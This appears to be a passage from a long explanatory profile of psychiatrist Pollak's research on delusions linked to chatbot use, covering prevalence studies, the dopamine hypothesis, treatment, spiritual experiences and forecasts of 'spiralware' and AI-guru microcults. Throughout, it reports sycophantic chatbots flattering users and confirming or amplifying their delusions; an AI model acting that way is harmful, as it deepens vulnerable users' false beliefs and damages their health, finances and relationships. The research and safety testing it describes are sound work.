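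The comparison has limits, and Augustin and colleagues treat it as a metaphor. In folie à deux, one person passes on a delusion that he or she already holds, whereas a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on and the delusion forms during the conversation. Pollak's remarks about power still seem useful for explaining why a user would defer to a chatbot.

### Who is affected, and how often

Although Pollak has become known for this subject, doctors have not been referring such patients to his clinic. He has spoken to many people about their episodes, but they were research participants or advisers. He is also sure that emergency departments are not overflowing with cases, which puzzles him because press coverage suggests the problem is common.

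Nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively and stay well. Pollak blames this partly on technology companies, which do not give researchers the access they need. Without that access, he says, the publicly available cases are "fairly worthless" as epidemiology. His group can also study a large collection of harmful cases reported to the Human Line Project, a Canadian charity. Nearly all the outcomes are bad, with estrangement and divorce among the milder ones, but people with milder experiences have little reason to report them. Even full access to chat logs would not completely solve the problem, because hundreds of researchers now hold fake delusional conversations with chatbots to test their safety, and these are hard to tell from real ones.

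OpenAI reported that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. However, many people with these illnesses would use ChatGPT anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many became ill because of it. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In Denmark, researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard went through the records of more than 54,000 patients and found dozens whose symptoms chatbots seemed to have made worse, according to Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania*.

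Pollak has the impression that those affected are older than typical patients with a first psychosis, who are in their late teens or early twenties. In his group's data they are in their mid-thirties or older. More of them are men, and more than expected may have neurodevelopmental diagnoses. He guesses that people who grew up without talking computers find them more overwhelming, though he admits that this could explain only part of the pattern, since young people also become deluded. Newspapers and charities may also be more likely to hear about people in their thirties and forties, because they are more likely to have a spouse, a job and savings to lose.

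A hospital study gives a rather different picture. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". The researchers found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and three raters sorted them:

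| What the notes showed | Patients |
|---|---|
| "AI psychosis" | 28 |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, but no record of chatbot use | 28 |

Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (61 per cent; Dolan, 2026) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher proportion than in the other two groups. Most of the 28 cases dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model.

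This could fit Pollak's account, since people in a first episode have no history of psychosis, though they may well have had other psychiatric problems. A first episode is also what one would expect if people happened to be using chatbots when an ordinary psychotic illness began. The raters classed AI as an "amplifier", which makes existing symptoms worse, in 18 of the 28 cases. At least seven patients must therefore have been in a first episode and, in the raters' view, already unwell before the chatbot made their symptoms worse.

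The two sets of cases also come from different sources. A hospital sees people ill enough to need treatment, and the Vanderbilt search could find only those whose doctors had mentioned AI in the notes. The search would miss someone who lost his savings to a delusion and recovered at home, but Pollak's data could easily include him.

### Was the illness coming anyway?

The main objection to Pollak's view is that chatbots only reveal an illness that was already developing. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the head of psychiatry at the University of Michigan points out that psychosis often begins after a trigger in someone with an underlying vulnerability. The trigger may be a strong drug, the end of a relationship or the loss of a job. According to the objection, a chatbot is another such trigger, and something else would have set off the illness without it.

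Pollak replies that some people recover in a way that would be odd for schizophrenia. He knows of one or two who took their ideas to a second chatbot, which told them the ideas made no sense and that they might be in trouble. If the first chatbot had only unmasked schizophrenia, he would expect the illness to continue and worsen after the person stopped using it. He concedes that this happens in some cases, and expects that those affected will include both people with strong risk factors and people with few.

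One or two cases are weak evidence, and some brief psychoses clear up by themselves, but the reply does show that a single explanation is unlikely to fit everyone. The first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis linked to a chatbot is similarly ambiguous. The patient recovered and later relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotics, so either could have caused the relapse.

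He is more guarded in his written work than on the podcast. *Playing with the dials of belief* says that chatbot use should usually be seen as triggering, prolonging or forming the background to a change in belief, rather than as its only cause. It also raises the possibility that heavy use is an early symptom rather than a cause, since a person whose world is starting to feel frightening and unpredictable may turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

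### Dopamine and treatment

Pollak noticed that the people in these cases often can't stop using the chatbot. Some use it for up to 16 hours a day, neglecting food and sleep, and find it exciting, like an intellectual journey. This made him think of dopamine and the brain's reward system. Some of these people were also taking stimulants, a common ADHD treatment that increases dopamine's effects.

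He reasoned that if dopamine was involved, the same problem should appear in people with Parkinson's disease, who take drugs to make up for the dopamine they have lost. Over the following months he heard of such cases in people who had just started these drugs. He deserves credit for making the prediction first, but the few cases are weak evidence. Parkinson's drugs can cause delusions and compulsive behaviour without any chatbot. People on stimulants may also spend more time online, or have been more vulnerable to begin with.

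*Playing with the dials of belief* turns the idea into a testable prediction. People with raised dopamine activity should give more weight to what a chatbot tells them, so their beliefs should change faster with a warm, agreeable chatbot than with one that disagrees with them. People on dopamine-blocking antipsychotics should change their beliefs more slowly.

Pollak is nevertheless wary of routinely giving these patients antipsychotics. Because some people seem to improve when they use the chatbot less, he would first try behavioural or cognitive approaches, such as more time outdoors and with people who see things differently. He warns against simply taking away someone's laptop, which can provoke great anger. He advises relatives to be curious about what the chatbot has been saying and to avoid ridicule. He admits that health services can rarely offer emergency psychological therapy.

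His preference for behavioural treatment is in slight tension with his dopamine hypothesis, which would be a reason to expect antipsychotics to work. Both ideas could be right if the drugs work but many patients need less. However, no trial has compared the approaches, and some of the people he knows of had only delusions at first but later developed hallucinations too. For acute delusional states, *Playing with the dials of belief* recommends the standard care for psychosis. His preference is therefore best read as a suggestion for milder cases under a doctor's supervision, and not as a reason for anyone to stop taking medication.

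The advice on assessment is less controversial. Augustin and colleagues want doctors to ask patients with unusual beliefs how much they use chatbots, whether they use them at night, and whether they have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else. If the patient agrees to share them, the transcripts could show almost day by day how a belief developed, which psychiatrists can rarely see.

### Groups and studies under way

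Much of this work at King's is now done under the name LAMBDA (Looking After Minds and Brains in the Digital Age). Morrin jointly leads it, according to King's College London's page *Hamilton Morrin*. The page also lists an ongoing project called Mind, Mental Health and AI, which appears to be the AI project on Pollak's own profile. The project aims to understand how AI affects mental health and to develop safer systems and support for users.

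In 2026 LAMBDA launched a series of three workshops, on belief, emotion and behaviour, to set a research agenda for AI safety in mental health. According to King's College London's *AI Mental Health Safety Workshop*, speakers at the first included Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project and Joshua Au-Yeung, who developed Psychosis-Bench. The test takes a chatbot through 12-turn conversations and tracks whether it confirms a delusion, enables harm or offers help along the way. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) argues for more tests of this kind, because many existing ones judge only a chatbot's last reply and would miss a slow drift.

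Morrin also leads a project on mental health harms associated with AI, funded by a grant from OpenAI. The grant is an obvious potential conflict of interest because OpenAI makes ChatGPT, but only a company could give researchers the usage data that Pollak says they lack.

Pollak also said on the podcast that his group hopes to publish some of the Human Line Project's cases, and that it is building an interactive demonstration in which the same conversation develops differently depending on how warm or sycophantic the chatbot is.

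The planned surveillance study matters most because it could help show how common cases of chatbot-associated delusions are, which is still unknown. Pollak wants to estimate the number of cases from electronic health records and a survey, "hopefully" with the Royal College of Psychiatrists. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a possible surveillance system in which doctors would send in short reports of suspected cases, patients could choose to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to later events such as hospital admissions and self-harm.

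## Unusual experience, belief and the limits of diagnosis

Pollak says he is interested in the benefits and adverse effects of meditation and other contemplative practices, what they do in the brain and how they feel to the person practising. He has published very little on the subject. His King's College London profile lists no meditation project, and PubMed, the main index of medical research, lists no meditation study by him. In 2026, he and the host of The Thinking Mind Podcast meant to discuss the subject but ran out of time.

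*The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (2026) quotes estimates that between 31 and 58 per cent of meditators have intense and unpleasant experiences, depending on the questionnaire, and that about 9 per cent have trouble functioning as a result. These estimates come from one-off surveys, so they depend on people's memories and on who chose to answer. Another group of researchers collected delusion-like ideas from Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation in *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a title that would also fit one of Pollak's chatbot cases.

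*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) includes a short passage on Buddhist philosophy. Murray Shanahan is a computer scientist at Imperial College London and also works for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The three borrow an idea from the Madhyamaka school, that nothing has a fixed essence of its own and that ordinary life works perfectly well anyway. They think it might steady people whose basic assumptions AI has shaken, but they cite no evidence that it does.

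### Revelation without illness

Most of what Pollak has said about anomalous experiences, such as revelations, mystical states and voices, concerns chatbots. He writes about them in Error Signals, a free newsletter that had 35 issues by late November 2026, according to Reletter's *Error Signals*. "Deep machines", a post from that autumn, opens with the mythologist Joseph Campbell's remark that the mystic swims in the waters where the schizophrenic drowns.

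On the podcast, Pollak described an "enormous blossoming" of spirituality involving AI. Some people have found their experiences with a chatbot transformative or even mystical, and some report no bad consequences. In his essay *AI and the ecology of belief*, which the blog Class Struggle Ecology reposted in March, Pollak (2026) admits that he had slipped into a habit he often complains about in others, studying only people who had lost touch with reality and neglecting a far larger group who had something like a revelation but came nowhere near a diagnosis.

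Pollak argues that the same properties of a chatbot might make one person deluded, give another a spiritual experience and change someone else's politics. If so, psychiatrists who keep debating whether some of these cases are "really" delusions will miss how chatbots change other people's beliefs.

The argument depends on a shared mechanism, which nobody has demonstrated. Pollak and colleagues point to April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Some people in online spiritual communities date their change of outlook to that time. But nobody has measured whether such experiences became more common. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations that month, so even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to sycophancy.

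Drawing on the work of the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, Pollak and colleagues also suggest how a chatbot could speed up a religious experience. In charismatic churches, God's voice at first feels like the believer's own, and seems to come from outside only after months of practice. People who cultivate "tulpas", or imagined companions, also practise for months before the companion seems to act by itself. Both groups have to imagine the other side of the conversation. A chatbot supplies it, so the process could be much faster, and there would be no congregation or pastor to notice if it went wrong.

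Some cases are hard to classify. Jules Evans, who writes the newsletter *Ecstatic Integration*, describes a man called Paul who was overworked, isolated and using AI intensively, and had stopped his ADHD medication. He spent several weeks in what Evans calls a "mystical-psychotic" state. Evans also invites readers to take a King's College London survey on deep, meaningful conversations with AI. The survey could bring in more of the harmless cases, but it can't show how common they are because it will mainly attract people who have had such a conversation.

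### Feeling, story and belief

Many philosophers treat a belief as the acceptance of a statement that could be written down and marked true or false. Pollak thinks this view is increasingly "not fit for purpose". He thinks people often come to believe things because someone has created the right mood, and that psychiatrists have underrated charisma, wishful reasoning and emotion. On the podcast, he asked how anyone would count the delusions in one of these cases, since there might be six, twelve or one. He thinks it is more accurate to say that the person is living inside a story.

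Pollak draws on phenomenological psychiatry, which starts from what an experience is like. Rosa Ritunnano and Jasper Feyaerts, two researchers he mentioned, treat delusions as attempts to make sense of an experience that feels enormously meaningful but is hard to understand. Karl Jaspers described a "delusional mood" in which the world seems full of significance before the person believes anything definite. Klaus Conrad used "apophany" for the next stage, when the significance begins to turn into a revelation. Pollak suspects that long chatbot conversations can produce the feeling of revelation, and that the delusion then develops to explain it. He and his colleagues suggest that doctors might step in during apophany, before the delusion becomes fixed.

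The idea does not fit easily with the Bayesian model in *Playing with the dials of belief*, which assumes the user has a statement to weigh. A delusional mood comes before any such statement.

Pollak has never believed in a sharp line between delusional and ordinary thinking. He would like researchers to map a continuum of experiences with AI, from mild and enjoyable distortions of reality to hospital admission, much as they already study psychotic-like experiences in the general population. So far his group knows most about the harmful end, which includes the 185 reports covered in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026).

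Pollak and colleagues use the term "philosophical vertigo" for a wider unsettled state in which people become unsure what counts as a mind or a machine, stop agreeing on whom to trust, and feel that everything is urgent and full of meaning. The authors treat AI-associated delusions as the visible extreme of this state, but say clearly that the wider condition is not psychosis.

They find a precedent in neurology. In the 1970s Norman Geschwind described patients with temporal lobe epilepsy who, between seizures, wrote compulsively about religion and the cosmos and always felt on the verge of some deep understanding. Members of online "spiral" communities, who share a belief in digital awakening, also produce vast amounts of such writing. People may enter this state for many different reasons, though nobody has systematically looked for a common brain mechanism. Even if these experiences form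 a continuum, most people may never move along it, and a mild, pleasant version doesn't necessarily lead to hospital.

### When the community is you and a chatbot

The usual definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that a person's community shares, so Pollak used to phone patients' families to check whether they shared the belief. He now worries about whom a psychiatrist should call. "These days your community might be you and Claude," he said on the podcast. If a person accepts no authority except the chatbot, the belief can be consistent with the view of the world they have developed together.

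What counts as a delusion also changes over time within a culture. In the early days of the internet, a patient who thought companies were controlling people's thoughts online seemed plainly deluded. Pollak now considers that a fair description of what social media algorithms do. A current example is the belief that AI is conscious. Pollak and colleagues cite polls in which about 10 per cent of adults think some AI already is, yet people who say so publicly are often called deluded.

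In the authors' summary of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 stresses that a delusion is fixed and resists contrary evidence. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that it must be demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, and outside what the culture accepts. The authors think psychiatrists' ability to identify a delusion by its content may decline "closer to zero", and they suggest paying more attention to how the belief affects the person's life.

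That prediction seems too strong. A chatbot's agreement doesn't stop a psychiatrist from asking the patient's family, and a false accusation against someone's mother is still false. Pollak is more convincing when he says that human communities of belief are shrinking too, because then the family may be no better a guide than the chatbot. Judging beliefs by their effects also has a drawback, since true beliefs can ruin a life and some false ones do no harm. Psychiatrists already rely heavily on effects, though, as Pollak's memories of the wards suggest.

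### Spiralware and microcults

*AI and the ecology of belief* discusses the pleasure of finding things out. Pollak thinks many people who "spiral" with a chatbot are on an intellectual journey, perhaps their first in years, because work or family has left no room for one. Their excitement is real, but they may overestimate how much they are directing the journey and mistake the thrill of learning for a revelation about the universe.

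He has a hunch that philosophers, mathematicians and novelists are partly protected because they are used to following an idea a long way. He immediately doubts it, since a mathematician outside her field might be as susceptible as anyone. Researchers could test this by comparing the occupations of people who spiral with those of other heavy chatbot users.

The same themes keep appearing in these conversations: simulated worlds, messiahs, cosmic technology and romance with the AI. Pollak proposes three sources for them:

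- **The training text.** Models learn from huge quantities of myth, scripture, science fiction and conspiracy theory, and recombine what they have learned.
- **The user.** A lonely person may turn the chatbot into a lover, and someone inclined to grandiosity may take up the part of messiah.
- **The exchange.** The user offers a fragment, the chatbot returns it in a more coherent and flattering form, and after many rounds they arrive at something neither would have produced alone.

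Pollak then makes some forecasts, which he warns contain "a great deal of speculation". The most obvious danger is that society breaks up into pairs of one human and one AI, but he thinks people will adapt before that happens. He finds "spiralware" very plausible, meaning models designed and sold to produce revelations, perhaps with more expensive subscriptions for deeper truths. Even if the large companies make their chatbots safer, others could sell the features they had removed. Many users had protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, because they missed the companions they had built with it.

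He also expects "microcults". Some would have a single member, who consults an AI as a private oracle that remembers every prayer. In others, a guru would release an AI copy of himself, and each follower would talk to it alone for as long as they liked. Coercive control takes a lot of work, which limits how many people a human leader can manipulate at once. An AI guru could praise and then humiliate thousands of followers separately, and the police would have no compound to raid. Pollak also imagines a shared family AI drawing a whole household into the same false beliefs, so that a worried friend would find the parents and children all in agreement.

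Other psychiatrists have objected to this kind of speculation. This surprises Pollak, because his profession is usually so cautious about risk, and he detects "a somewhat reactionary edge" in the objections. He answers that people who write about AI routinely work through scenarios to prepare for them, and that he would rather be wrong about a silly scenario than be caught unaware. It took years to begin to understand what social media might be doing to children, and AI is moving much faster.

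This is a good reason to think ahead, but false alarms cause problems too, as Pollak knows from the needless requests for immunotherapy at his clinic.

### The age of neurotic AI

Another essay starts from a Reddit post about Google's chatbot Gemini. In response to a fairly standard biomedical question, Gemini produced pages of what looked like private planning, then promises to be rigorous, then a long run of affirmations. Several times, the output included a statement that the answer was coming, followed by more affirmations. Eventually Gemini gave an ordinary answer.

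In *The age of neurotic AI is here*, Pollak calls AI systems "neurotic" if they can repeatedly inspect and describe themselves but can't fix the problems they find. He says he is not making a claim about AI suffering. The essay had appeared by 3 January 2026, when Aftab recommended it.

Pollak offers a mechanical explanation for why a model can get stuck writing sentences that begin "I will". Training rewards models for announcing plans and promising care, because this looks competent. A model also predicts each new word from the text already in the conversation, so several of these sentences make another more likely.

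He compares this with what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss attractor", the tendency of copies of Claude 4 to drift into meditative language and Buddhist imagery when they talked to each other at length. Pollak doubts that the amount of such material in the training text explains the drift, because Sanskrit terms and mystical poetry are rare in it. That complicates his account of where the themes in human spirals come from. But such writing may still be common where two speakers are already discussing consciousness and admiring each other.

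The essay is more about people than machines. Pollak draws on the psychologist Nick Chater, who argues that we make up explanations of our own minds as we go along and then mistake them for observations. Pollak often gets caught in anxious loops, and because they feel serious, he assumes something serious must be wrong. Seeing a machine with no body and nothing to fear produce the same kind of anxious talk makes it easier for him to doubt his own.

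Pollak sees an uncomfortable consequence for psychiatrists, who already tend to judge distress more by patterns of behaviour than by what patients say about themselves. Critics have rightly attacked them for ignoring the content of patients' experience, and his own interest in phenomenology gives him a reason to attend to it. The two views are compatible if a patient's account is a good guide to what an experience means to them but a poor guide to what caused it.

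### What he wants from psychiatry and AI companies

Pollak told the podcast that psychiatrists risk "consigning ourselves to irrelevance", and expected trouble from colleagues for saying so. When he raises AI with them, they talk about analysing large data sets, writing clinic letters or predicting who will respond to a drug. Others design specialised therapy apps. He doesn't object to this work, but most people who use AI for therapy use general-purpose chatbots, and he wants psychiatrists to study those.

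He also thinks psychiatrists need a broader knowledge of human nature. Although he is a biological psychiatrist with a dopamine hypothesis of his own, he called himself "a sort of closet Jungian" and said that ideas such as projection would be more immediately useful here than working out which neurotransmitters are involved.

Pollak complains that a small and socially narrow group of technology workers decides how AI systems behave. He wants people with mental illness to have a say in the design, including those whose illness has nothing to do with AI. Otherwise, he expects existing biases and exclusion to become much worse. He would also like the companies to use clearer labels. OpenAI has offered a choice of chatbot personalities, but he thought the setting was too hard to find to make much difference. He guesses that fewer people would spiral with a chatbot openly labelled a "sycophantic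 cheerleader".

Labelling a system as artificial may not be enough, because people who know this can still respond to it socially. Pollak and colleagues therefore want philosophy to become an ordinary civic skill. Their aim is "philosophical corrigibility", which means being clear about what would change your mind while still holding beliefs firmly enough to act on them. They cite school philosophy programmes that improved critical thinking, but this is only indirect evidence that philosophy would protect an adult who is experiencing a revelation.

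In autumn 2026 Pollak wrote in Error Signals from a North Carolina conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition, where researchers hoped to agree on what to do about AI's psychological effects. At the end of the podcast, he said that some lonely or neurodivergent people get a sense of belonging from a chatbot that they have never had before, and he thinks researchers must listen to them. The same use can destabilise someone else, so any general rule will run into difficulty. He expects it to take years to work out which features of the user and the AI make the difference.
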